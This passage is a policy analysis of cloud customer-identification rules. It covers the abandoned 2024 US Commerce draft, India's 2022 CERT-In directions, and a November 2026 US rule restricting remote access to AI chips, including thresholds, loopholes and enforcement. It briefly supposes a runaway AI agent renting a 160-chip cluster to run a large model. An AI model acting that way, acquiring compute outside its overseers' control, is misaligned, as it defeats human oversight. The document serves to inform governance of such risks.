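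The draft covered US companies that sell infrastructure as a service, including US resellers. It did not count their foreign subsidiaries as US providers, although a subsidiary that resold its parent's machines might have qualified as a foreign reseller. A "US person" meant a citizen, a permanent resident, a company organised under US law, or anyone located in the United States, including a foreign hacker working from a hotel in Miami.

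### What a company would have had to check

Each company would have written its own customer identification programme, suited to its size and risks. It would first have had to establish whether a customer and all of its beneficial owners were US persons. If they were, the rest of the rule would not have applied. A company could not accept a customer's claim to be American without checking it, but the draft required only "reasonable due diligence" and did not specify what that involved.

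Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the company would have collected the details described in the first section, such as name, address and means of payment. The legal text also called for where the customer would use the service, the wallet address if the customer paid in cryptocurrency, and the date and time of each access to the account. The department left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

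The company then had to verify these details, using documents, other methods, or both. It needed a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity, which is a lower standard than proof. Its programme had to specify when it would refuse or close an account if it couldn't reach that belief, and how an honest customer could appeal. The draft called for verification before the account opened, but let companies grant restricted or closely monitored access during the check. Unless the restrictions were tight, an attack that takes a few hours could finish before the check did.

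Companies would have kept the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The records could have helped even when the check failed to stop an attack. If a victim discovered a break-in after 18 months, the police could still have asked who had rented the server, how that person paid and where they connected from. Even if the customer gave a false name, a real payment trail could have given the police a lead.

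The draft would not have covered Charles Parks, who took $3.5 million of computing from two cloud companies, because he was an American in Nebraska. It would also have missed thieves who use other people's keys or accounts.

### Resellers, certificates and penalties

US resellers would have had the same duties as other providers but could have adopted the programme of the company whose machines they resold. A US company would have had to make sure that its foreign resellers ran programmes that met the same standards. The department could have demanded a copy of a reseller's programme within ten days. If the US company learned that a reseller was not checking its customers or not trying in good faith to prevent abuse, it would have had to take steps to close the reseller's account. It would have had 30 days to end the relationship once it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem.

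This would have addressed a weakness, since resellers often stand between the user and the company that owns the machines. But a US company had to act only if it received evidence, and a company that earns money from a reseller has little reason to look for it. The department could investigate companies it considered risky and ask for an audit, which would have reduced this problem if the department had enough staff.

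Every year, each company would have had to certify that it had reviewed its programme and updated it for new threats. It would also have had to report how many customers it had, who its foreign resellers were, and how many foreign accounts remained unverified. For each unverified account, it would have had to state when it would close the account and how it would stop the customer from opening another.

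These numbers could have helped the department compare companies, which outsiders find hard to do. But they would have been easy to misread, because a company that checks carefully will find more customers it can't verify than one that accepts any plausible document. The careless company might therefore have looked better.

The Commerce Secretary could also have banned or restricted accounts for a particular foreigner, or for foreigners in a country that was a major source of abuse. Each measure would have lasted up to a year and could have been renewed, but companies would have had 180 days after the decision to apply it. The department justified the rule by saying that foreign hackers quickly move to new servers, so a delay that long would have made this power nearly useless against them. It was better suited to use against a negligent reseller or a government that tolerates hackers.

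Violations carried civil or criminal penalties under IEEPA. The maximum civil penalty in 2024 was about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. In the first section's invented example, an operator would turn away a harmful paying customer only if the expected penalty was at least $75,000. A fine of $370,000 would deter that operator only if the authorities caught at least one case in five.

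However, the draft mainly penalised companies for lacking a programme or failing to file a certificate. The department could find either failure in its own files, without waiting for a crime, so it would probably have caught a company that ignored the rule. A company with an orderly programme that rarely stopped anyone would have faced much less risk of a penalty, so operators had a stronger reason to have a procedure than to make it work.

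### Reports on large training runs

The draft would also have required US cloud companies to report when a foreigner trained a large AI model that could help with hacking. Their deadline would have been 15 days after the transaction or after learning about the training. Foreign resellers would have reported to the US company, which would have had 30 days from the transaction to pass the report on.

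The report had to identify the customer and the type of chip, and estimate the number of operations and the start and end dates. It also had to describe how the customer protected the finished model from theft, and any serious security incident from the past four years. Much of this is information only the customer has.

The draft required companies to report what they knew, and it defined knowledge broadly to include awareness that something was very likely. A company could not avoid the requirement by deliberately ignoring the facts. In one of the draft's examples, a US company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines housed in another firm's colocation building. The US company had to report the training, but the colocation firm did not.

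The department planned to set the size of a reportable model in a later notice. Biden's order used 10²⁶ operations in the meantime.

### The exemption for firms that fight abuse

A company could have avoided the identification programme by showing, in an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program", that it had another way to deter abuse. The Commerce Secretary would have had to approve the program after consulting the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs. The exemption did not cover the reports on large training runs.

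The draft required the programme to list warning signs ("red flags"), such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity and complaints from victims or the police, and to explain how the company would detect and respond to them. The company could then contact the customer, accept only trusted means of payment, suspend the account or call the police. It could also do nothing if the circumstances justified that. Senior managers had to approve and oversee the programme. The Secretary could revoke the exemption at any time.

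When deciding on an application for an exemption, the Secretary would have considered whether the company had joined a group that shared information about abuse while protecting customers' privacy. The exemption would have given companies a commercial reason to warn one another about abusers, and smaller companies could have used the group's tools and expertise.

Voluntary cooperation with the police also counted in a company's favour. That makes sense for investigations, but it can add to the constitutional problem of companies searching on the government's behalf. The more a company needs to help the police to keep its exemption, the more easily a defendant can argue that its searches were really the government's.

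### The draft's status now

Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order for Infrastructure as a Service IaaS providers including user identification* records no step after public comments on the Commerce Department's proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024. The entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy, titled *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the draft.

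Only one of its two legal foundations, President Trump's 2021 order, remains in force. Trump revoked the other, Biden's AI order, on 20 January 2025, as The White House (2025) noted when it renewed the cyber emergency that March. This removed the instruction behind the duties for foreign resellers and the reports on training runs. congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) reproduces the renewal of 24 March 2026, which still lists the 2021 order and marks Biden's as revoked.

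The department could therefore still finish the core of the rule, the checks on foreign customers, without a new act of Congress. After such a long gap, it would probably consult the public again. Meanwhile, the government has put more effort into export controls. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Initiates Rescission of AI Diffusion Framework* describes guidance that calls for stricter checks when companies supply advanced chips to cloud companies or through them. A 2026 export rule on AI chips continues in that direction.

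### Checking only the largest customers

Egan and Heim had proposed a different design in 2023, in which cloud companies would identify only customers who buy computing above a threshold. The government would define the threshold in total operations, set it high enough to exclude nearly everyone except developers of the most advanced models, and review it regularly as training became more efficient.

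Above the threshold, a seller would identify the customer, look for signs of fraud and keep records. It would tell the government about any customer who matched a high-risk profile supplied by the government. Sellers would also have to cooperate to catch customers who split their work among several sellers. Egan and Heim wanted the Commerce Department to build its own expertise and persuade other countries to adopt the same standards.

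Egan and Heim were partly responding to a gap in US export controls. China could not legally import the best chips, but Chinese companies could rent them over the internet. A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have banned such rentals. Egan and Heim argued that a ban would take business from US companies and encourage China to build its own supply. A seller can cut off a cloud customer at any time, but nobody can take back an exported chip. They therefore preferred to monitor large customers and refuse only the dangerous ones.

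The table compares the customers whom the two designs would have identified. For Egan and Heim's scheme it assumes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

| Customer | Bureau's 2024 draft | Egan and Heim's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign hacker who rents one server for a week | Yes | No |
| American criminal who rents one server for a week | No | No |
| Foreign group that runs an open-weight model on 160 chips for a month | Yes | No |
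| Foreign company that trains a leading model | Yes, with a report | Yes |
| American company that trains a leading model | No | Yes |
| Thief with somebody else's key or account | No | No |
| Foreign customer of a foreign cloud company with its own machines abroad | No | Only if that country joins |

Egan and Heim left inference out of their proposal, though they thought governments might want to oversee it later. The omission matters more now than in 2023, because open-weight models have become more capable, and the customer in the table with 160 chips would stay far below the threshold.

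The threshold makes the cost of the checks almost irrelevant. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $197 million, and a thorough background check for $4,500 would add 0.002 percent. The Bureau's draft would have caught many more ordinary abusers, but it would also have required companies to check every foreign student who rented a machine for an afternoon.

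A government could combine these approaches by requiring a cheap automatic check of every customer, a fuller check when a customer's spending passes a few thousand dollars, and a report when someone trains a very large model. The fuller check would cover a customer using 160 chips, who falls below Egan and Heim's threshold, without burdening students.

### The industry's objections

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association of cloud companies, datacenters, web hosts and domain name sellers, asked the department to withdraw the draft. Most of its members are small or medium-sized businesses. Not all larger companies were hostile. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), whose members include global cloud companies, acknowledged the draft's security aim, and Microsoft had called for identity checks on major users of AI computing. A large company can spread the cost of a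 compliance department over many more customers than a small host can.

The coalition first objected to the draft's scope. The draft defined the service as one on which customers can run software that is "not predefined", but didn't explain what that meant. The department said the definition included content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors, and proxy services, which pass on a user's traffic. The coalition replied that customers don't install their own software on such services. It feared the definition could also cover blogs, email and online storage. The Motion Picture Association, Hollywood's trade association, had already argued for including web hosting and domain name registration.

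The coalition also argued that a company can't tell who is foreign without checking everybody. Anyone can claim to be American, and a company that guesses wrong risks a fine. A cautious company would therefore demand identification from all its customers, which would force "everyone in effect to get a license to use the Internet". The draft was unclear on this point. Its introduction called for basic information from all prospective customers, but the legal text required the full list only from foreign ones.

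The coalition questioned whether verifying foreign customers' identities would work, relying on a September 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of industry executives. The panel concluded that verification would be unlikely to reduce the abuse of American servers and might cause friction with allies. Some commenters had raised the same doubt in 2021.

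The coalition thought the department had greatly underestimated the cost. It cited a 2022 Fenergo survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review, compared with the department's estimate of $39. Reviews at the banks took 31 to 210 days. The coalition expected foreign customers to move to sellers in other countries, and some users to give up services that protect their security and privacy.

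It preferred programmes that look for abuse directly, and wanted the industry to develop and test them before any rule took effect. It asked for safe harbours, steps that would protect a company from punishment if it followed them. It also wanted companies to be allowed to rely on a customer's written statement about the AI model the customer was training.

### How well the objections hold up

The complaint that the rule is too broad is justified. It might apply to blogs, which are of little use for breaking into a hospital's computers, and that will worry honest companies more than criminals. The department could have fixed this by limiting the rule to rented servers and AI chips. The narrower rule would have missed some tools that criminals use to hide, such as First VPN, but it would have been easier to defend and enforce.

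The evidence on cost has several weaknesses. Banks' figures come from reviewing complicated corporate customers to satisfy laws against money laundering, so they are probably a poor guide to the cost of checking a person who wants to rent one server. Fenergo also has a commercial interest, because it sells software for these reviews. The department's estimate assumed that each company would gain only 100 to 1,000 new customers a year who needed a check, which must be far too few for the largest clouds.

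The department's figures also support the small companies' complaint about paperwork. In the low estimate, a company with 100 new foreign customers a year would spend $3,894 on checking them ($39 per customer) and $6,601 on updating and certifying its programme ($66 per customer). For the industry as a whole, the department expected updates to the programmes to cost more than the checks in both its low and high estimates. Dropping most of the yearly paperwork for small companies would have saved a lot of money with little loss of security.

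Nobody measured the rule's benefits. The department admitted that it lacked the data to put a value on them, so the coalition was right that the draft had no good evidence of effectiveness. If the average ransom payment is about $5 million, as Rohlf estimated for 2024, preventing roughly 35 payments a year would cover the department's highest cost estimate of $171.7 million. If banks' lowest price of $500 per check applied to a million new customers, the rule would have to prevent about 100 payments a year to cover the checks alone. The rule might well prevent 35 payments a year, but whether it would prevent 100 is much less certain.

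The advisory panel's conclusion deserves some weight, though its members came from the industry that would have paid for the scheme. The panel considered a version that included national identification information. The department later dropped the identification numbers, which removed some of the burden and privacy risk but did not resolve the panel's doubts about effectiveness, since criminals can evade a lighter check more easily.

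Identity checks are useful even though customers can use false papers, but false papers are a serious objection to relying on the checks alone. The man behind First VPN needed only a false name to get around cautious hosts. A host that verifies names would force such a customer to find a matching document and means of payment, and to find new ones each time a host closes his account. Identity checks were also among the obstacles that AI agents handled worst in the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 tests. A professional spy service will get past the checks, but many abusers are less capable.

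The risk to privacy is a stronger objection. A log of every time a foreign customer opened an account, and from which internet address, is a partial record of that person's movements. Journalists and dissidents abroad have good reasons not to want anyone to have such a record. The records would also attract thieves, as suggested by Anthropic's case of the hacker who collected his victims' identity documents. A company could reduce the danger by having a specialist confirm a customer's identity and keeping only the result. The department had asked for advice on technology for doing this, but its draft still required companies to keep a copy or description of any document they relied on.

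The coalition's preference for programmes against abuse is reasonable, because such a programme can catch an American criminal or a hijacked account that an identity check would miss. The exemption in the draft offered much of what the coalition wanted by letting companies choose their method, though they still had to do something. The two sides disagreed about whether companies without a programme should face any consequences. If the programmes remain voluntary, only careful companies will run them, and harmful customers will go to the others.

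The coalition's proposal on AI training is less convincing because a customer who intends to misuse a model will still sign a statement that it is harmless. The statement would be useful only if the cloud company also checked it against chip counts and the other outside signals described in the previous section.

### India's directions of 2022

India's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government agency that handles cyber incidents, issued binding directions on 28 April 2022 to datacenters, cloud companies, companies that rent out virtual servers, and VPN services. A VPN (virtual private network) sends a user's internet traffic through its own servers, which hides the user's IP address from the websites they visit.

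These companies must keep their customers' validated names, addresses and telephone numbers for at least five years after the customer leaves. They must also record the dates of service, the internet addresses they assigned to the customer, the email and internet addresses used to sign up, the customer's purpose in hiring the service, and who owns the customer if it is a company.

The directions are broader than the American draft in nearly every respect. They apply to both Indian and foreign customers, have no minimum size, require records to be kept for five years instead of two, and offer no exemption for companies with a good programme against abuse. CERT-In later explained that they cover foreign companies that serve users in India, but not the private networks that businesses run for their own staff. The directions are less detailed than the draft about how to check identity. They require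 "validated" names but don't prescribe a method, so a company could claim to have complied whether it looked at a passport or only confirmed a telephone number.

Asking for the customer's purpose seems the least useful part of the directions, because a criminal can write "web hosting" just as a legitimate customer would. The answer might help a company that later compares it with the customer's traffic, but the directions don't require that comparison.

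The same document requires companies and public bodies to report cyber incidents to CERT-In within six hours of noticing them and to keep system activity logs for 180 days. Together with the customer records, these rules are meant to let investigators trace an attack to an internet address and then to a person.

The directions were due to take effect after 60 days. CERT-In then extended the deadline to 25 September 2022 for small businesses, and gave all hosting and VPN companies until the same date to set up customer validation. Ignoring the directions was punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 100,000 rupees (about $1,300 at the time), or both. A law passed in 2023 raised the maximum fine to 10 million rupees (roughly $120,000). A large company could easily afford even the higher fine, so the threat of prison for its staff in India is probably the stronger deterrent.

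### The VPN companies leave

Many VPN companies promise their users not to record who used which address. The directions would have forced them to break that promise, so several removed their servers from India. ExpressVPN announced its withdrawal on 2 June 2022. Surfshark and NordVPN followed the same month, and Proton VPN left in September. The minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, had said that companies unwilling to follow the rules were free to leave.

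Their Indian customers could keep using the services. ExpressVPN, for example, offered servers in Singapore and Britain that gave users an Indian internet address. The police still received no customer records from these companies, and the servers were now also outside the reach of Indian courts and police.

This supports the American coalition's warning that identity rules can drive business abroad, but VPN companies are an extreme case. They sell anonymity, so the rule undermined their product, and they can rent replacement servers in another country within days. A company can't move a datacenter full of AI chips so easily. Its foreign customers could still go elsewhere, most likely if they could get the same chips nearby without an identity check.

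Civil liberties groups also objected. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights organisation, criticised the amount of personal data that companies would have to store while India had no general data protection law. It supported SnTHostings, a small hosting company that challenged the directions in the Delhi High Court in September 2022. A company that small had to worry about its customers' privacy and also about the cost of validating and storing records.

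### Whether abuse has fallen

There have been few public signs of enforcement. The clearest came around the start of 2025, when Apple and Google removed several VPN apps, including Cloudflare's widely used 1.1.1.1, from their Indian stores after a government demand. The government did not say publicly whether missing customer records were the reason. Pressuring the two app stores was much simpler than prosecuting companies with no staff in India, just as disconnecting McColo was easier than prosecuting its customers.

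The available statistics don't show whether the directions reduced abuse. CERT-In counted about 1.4 million cyber incidents in both 2021 and 2022, 1.6 million in 2023 and 2.0 million in 2024. But the directions also made reporting compulsory, which should raise the count even if attacks stay the same. The figures also measure attacks on Indian victims, and many of those attacks come from servers in other countries, so customer records at Indian datacenters could do little about them.

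A better test would use complaints about servers located in India. Researchers could compare the number of phishing sites and botnet controllers on Indian hosts before and after September 2022 with the numbers in similar countries that had no such rule. They would also need to measure how long each stayed online and check whether the abusers had moved to hosts abroad. The police could report how often a customer record led them to a suspect and how often the name on it was false. Neither CERT-In nor independent researchers appear to have published such figures.

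## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips

India's directions and the abandoned American draft put the duty to identify customers on companies that sell computing power. A US rule in effect since 19 November 2026 also puts pressure on their chip suppliers. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign datacenter that it knows gives large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

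It is an interim final rule, so companies must already obey it even though the Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The text calls AI "Super Intelligence" because of a presidential order on terminology.

### Renting what they could not buy

In October 2023 the Bureau banned unlicensed exports of advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It did not expressly say whether the ban covered chips that stayed in Malaysia while a Chinese company used them over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly because datacenters there rented computing power to Chinese companies. Some of the chips were probably also smuggled to China.

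Operators who rented to Chinese companies could cite official advice. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau concluded in January 2009 that export rules did not cover selling computing capacity over the cloud, because the seller sends the user no goods, software or technology. It reaffirmed this in 2014.

The new rule restricts these rentals everywhere outside the United States. It also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because the Bureau considers smuggling more likely there. Companies with a US parent are exempt from this second requirement if the supplier reports the shipments every month.

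### The threshold of 12 million TPP

The datacenter control applies when Chinese or other embargoed companies get access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold.

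The table uses National Law Review's figures for the TPP of each chip. The B300 is a newer Nvidia chip.

| Chips available to Chinese companies | TPP per chip | Total TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 H100s | 15,832 | 2.5 million | 21% |
| 640 H100s | 15,832 | 10.1 million | 84% |
| 758 H100s | 15,832 | 12.0 million | Just over 100% |
| 160 B300s | 54,000 | 8.6 million | 72% |
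| 223 B300s | 54,000 | 12.0 million | Just over 100% |

Wijk thought a runaway agent would need a cluster of 160 H100s, the number in the first row, to run a very large model. A Chinese company could rent four such clusters at one datacenter without putting that datacenter over the threshold.

Renting 757 H100s costs about $1.5 million a month at the October 2026 price. At 40 percent utilisation, they would take more than ten years to do 10²⁶ operations, the size at which Biden's AI order made a training run reportable. The computing power allowed under the threshold is therefore nowhere near enough to train a leading model in a single datacenter. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that the withdrawn rule of January 2025 let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

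TPP measures the chips' speed, not how long the customer uses them. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a day exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year does not. Total operations would be a better measure of what someone can train, but a supplier has to decide before any computing starts, and it can calculate the TPP from the order form. The threshold also allows fewer chips as they get faster. Three of Nvidia's GB300 racks, with 72 chips each, are just under it, and four exceed it.

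Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not settle whether an operator has to add together the chips rented by separate Chinese customers. If 100 such customers each rent a server with eight H100s, each has access to about 127,000 TPP, around 1 percent of the threshold, but together they have 12.7 million. If the Bureau adds them up, a GPU rental company will have to know who owns even its smallest customers. Otherwise, it can concentrate on the few that rent hundreds of chips.

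Operators must also add together the computing power they provide from "linked" datacenters, meaning sites connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. A company that rents 300 H100s to Chinese customers at each of three linked sites provides 14.2 million TPP and needs a licence. If the sites were unconnected, each would be counted separately, at only 4.7 million TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

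A customer could also divide its work among unrelated operators. Four rentals of 700 H100s each would give it 2,800 chips, slightly more than the 2,700 needed to reach 10²⁶ operations in three years. No operator would see more than 11.1 million TPP. To train one model on all the chips, the customer would have to connect the sites, and the Bureau might then argue that they were linked. But somebody would first have to notice the connection, which would probably require the kind of information sharing that Seferis and Fist proposed.

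### What operators have to do

A datacenter can break the rule without buying or moving any chips. If it starts to rent more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies, the Bureau treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips, which needs a licence. Whoever has the hardware is responsible, including an operator that had no part in importing it. WilmerHale adds that datacenters run by US companies abroad are not exempt from this control.

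The Bureau says the datacenter's owner, its operator or any "other party making the transfer" may apply for the licence. In a colocation hall, the landlord, the tenant that owns the servers and any cloud company that rents them out will have to agree on who applies. The landlord may not know that a licence is needed.

As in the 2024 draft, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Providers need to know more than who their direct customer is, because the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or helps to train a model for a Chinese company, or supplies it with one.

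Operators may be able to tell from chip counts and network traffic that a Singaporean customer is training a model, but few can tell from their own records who ordered the training. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises datacenters to obtain written statements about what customers will do, prohibit resale to restricted companies, and reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off. A dishonest customer will sign such a contract, but it lets the operator end the rental as soon as it learns the truth, without arguing over its right to do so.

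Datacenters that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates that the deadline is 17 February 2027, and warns that operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied. This is harsh because operators cannot control how quickly the Bureau decides. The Bureau reviews applications case by case and has not defined the "significant volume" of computing power that triggers the deadline, though WilmerHale thinks it probably means 12 million TPP. An operator that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions".

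The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose which products or videos to show a user. The exemption excludes any system that generates new content, and the supplier must tell the Bureau who the customer is, how much TPP it gets and what checks took place. Katten found a passage in the rule's introduction that seems to require a licence for recommender systems after 90 days anyway, and advises companies to confirm that they can use the exemption.

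The exemption is also hard to police. Companies train recommender systems on the same chips they use for chatbots. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier can recognise training, but they did not test whether it could tell the two kinds of model apart. An operator will mostly have to rely on what the customer declares.

### Chip suppliers as enforcers

Export law normally penalises a supplier that knew, or had good reason to know, that a sale was forbidden. The November rule requires suppliers to ask about a datacenter's customers and treats a refusal to answer as a warning sign. This makes it much harder for a supplier that asked no questions to argue that it knew nothing.

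The process works as follows:

1. The supplier asks a foreign datacenter how it checks its customers, and whether companies or people from China or another embargoed country directly or indirectly own or control any of them.
2. If the datacenter won't or can't give enough information, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knows the chips will serve a prohibited use.
3. The supplier must then clear up the doubt, get a licence or give up the sale.
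4. If it ships without a licence, it must tell the datacenter in writing that a later change of use may need one.

The Bureau also expects suppliers to keep records of those checks, according to the law firm K&L Gates. This makes the supplier a kind of inspector. It has no power to enter the customer's building, but it can refuse to sell, which may worry a GPU rental company more than a fine would.

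Suppose a company rents 800 H100s to a Chinese customer and wants to buy 1,000 more for other customers (invented numbers). At $2.74 an hour, the Chinese customer brings in up to $19.2 million a year. The new chips would bring in up to $24 million, but no supplier will sell them while the company keeps its customer list secret. The company therefore has a strong reason to disclose the list and either get a licence or reduce the Chinese rental. If it already has all the chips it wants, suppliers can't pressure it by refusing to sell, and only the Bureau can make it comply.

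Suppliers have mixed motives because they earn money from the sales they are supposed to refuse. US export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. If a supplier keeps 60 cents of every dollar as profit (again an invented figure), the maximum fine deters it only if the chance of having to pay is above 30 percent. But when chips are scarce, the supplier can sell them to someone else at the same price, so even a small risk of a fine is a good reason to refuse. Chips were scarce when the rule took effect, and suppliers may be less careful when chips are harder to sell.

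*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Huang resigned days before the rule appeared, amid allegations about a person linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that the US government reportedly wanted to blacklist. He later returned as chief executive. These are press reports about allegations, but even if the allegations are false, a chip maker has obvious commercial reasons to trust a large customer.

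The presumption also works only against a datacenter that provides no customer list, so a datacenter can avoid it by giving its supplier a false list to file. A careful supplier could compare the list with its own sales records. If it had sold the datacenter 10,000 chips and the declared customers used 3,000, it could ask about the other 7,000. It would still have trouble discovering that a declared customer in Singapore was a front for someone else.

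The Insider's *Крупные банки начали проверять дата-центры в Юго-Восточной Азии*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks have also asked datacenter clients in Southeast Asia who is using their chips and demanded proof that they comply with the rule. Lenders froze preparations for a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. A bank that has lent money against chips could lose money if its client can no longer rent them out. It can also keep asking for information for as long as the loan lasts, whereas the supplier has the most influence before delivery.

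### The customer check in the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, had already set conditions for considering licences to export certain chips to China and Macau. One condition is that the company receiving the chips must have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to stop unauthorised parties from using them remotely. The Federal Register text also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.

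In this case the datacenter may be in China, and its Chinese customers may use the chips legally. The check is meant to exclude prohibited users, such as those US export controls ban by name or for what they do. US officials will find it hard to verify what a Chinese datacenter does, though they can refuse the next licence if they learn of a violation. The condition applies only to companies that receive chips under these licences, while the November rule covers datacenters that never applied for one.

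### Doubts about the Bureau's authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government power over exports of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale questions whether this power extends to services that a foreign company sells on machines outside the US. The Bureau itself had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would expand the law to cover remote access. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it has not become law.

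Supporters of the rule can reply that asking Congress for a clear statement does not prove that the Bureau lacked the power. The Bureau calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones and has written the requirement as a condition on how companies use American chips. That argument seems strong for new shipments, since export controls have long depended on what a buyer will do with the goods. It is weaker for chips a datacenter already owns, because they stay in the same rack with the same owner, and the Bureau has to call a new rental contract a "transfer" to bring them under the law.

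The Bureau also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. It says the 2023 control has always required a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a datacenter's computing power. Because the second condition depends on the share used and not the amount, a small datacenter that rented 100 of its 160 chips to a Chinese company might have broken the law even though it was far below 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about past deployments "contestable". The Bureau encourages companies to report their own violations, while Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice would have good grounds to argue that it had no warning.

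The legal doubts may have little effect on suppliers for now. A chip maker that thinks the rule goes too far would have to risk a penalty to test it in court, but it can avoid that risk by turning down a few customers. A large foreign operator that loses its main tenant has more reason to sue.

The rule may lack full support inside the government. The Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Agencies do not usually attribute their own rules to others, and WilmerHale interprets the wording as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule. However, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported shortly before the release that the Commerce Department, which includes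 the Bureau, was completing the rule and could use it to answer its critics. If the Bureau was reluctant, it might grant licences generously or investigate few datacenters, and the case-by-case review would allow this.

### Governments in the affected countries

The Bureau has threatened to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, and to lower their status under US export controls. When it reviews licences for shipments to any of the five countries, it will also consider how well that country enforces its own controls. The five governments therefore have a reason to check datacenters even if they dislike the rule.

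Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country does not enforce US export controls but does not want anyone to use Singapore to get around them, according to The Insider. He promised very tough measures against companies that break Singapore's own laws. The Vanguard USA reports that in the week before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said datacenters there would have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use. Such disclosures could help expose an operator that hides part of its capacity from its suppliers.

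Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions recent comments by President Trump about restricting the datacenters that US companies run abroad, but it is unclear what policy might follow. The Bureau does not appear to have changed the rule in its first two weeks. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), published on 3 December, still describes the November requirements.

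### Theft and small customers

The rule does almost nothing about stolen compute. A thief who uses a stolen API key or a hijacked cloud account appears in the operator's records as the real owner, so checking the customer's nationality would not reveal the thief. Even the China-linked espionage group that Google suspects of running AI models in its victims' cloud accounts would go unnoticed this way. Checks on new customers might stop some fraudsters who open accounts under false names, but only if the datacenter verifies identities more thoroughly than the rule clearly requires.

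The rule could increase demand for stolen access. Chinese developers who lose a legal source of computing power might turn to resellers of stolen keys, who already serve buyers in sanctioned countries. The effect would probably be small, because a company that needs hundreds of chips for months can't rely on keys that victims keep cancelling.

Most harmful paying customers are also outside the rule. It does not apply to a criminal gang from Brazil or Romania, however many chips the gang rents, unless an embargoed company owns it or benefits from the work. A Chinese espionage group with 160 H100s is well under the limit, using a fifth of the permitted amount. The Bureau is concerned with who gets enough computing power to build or run advanced models, and does not ask operators to check whether customers are sending phishing emails.

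National Law Review notes that the rule does not cover chips installed in the United States, because they have not been exported. This rule therefore requires a licence for a Chinese company to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, but not in Virginia. The 2024 draft would at least have required the seller in Virginia to identify the company.

The rule may still help with small-scale abuse as a side effect. A datacenter that has to prove to its chip supplier who owns its customers needs a system for identifying them, and it can then use that system at little extra cost to recognise a banned customer who returns or to answer a police request. How much the rule helps depends largely on whether the Bureau adds small Chinese customers together. If it does, sellers abroad will have to ask for proof of ownership even from someone who wants one server for an afternoon, and the easiest way to find the Chinese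 customers will be to check everybody.
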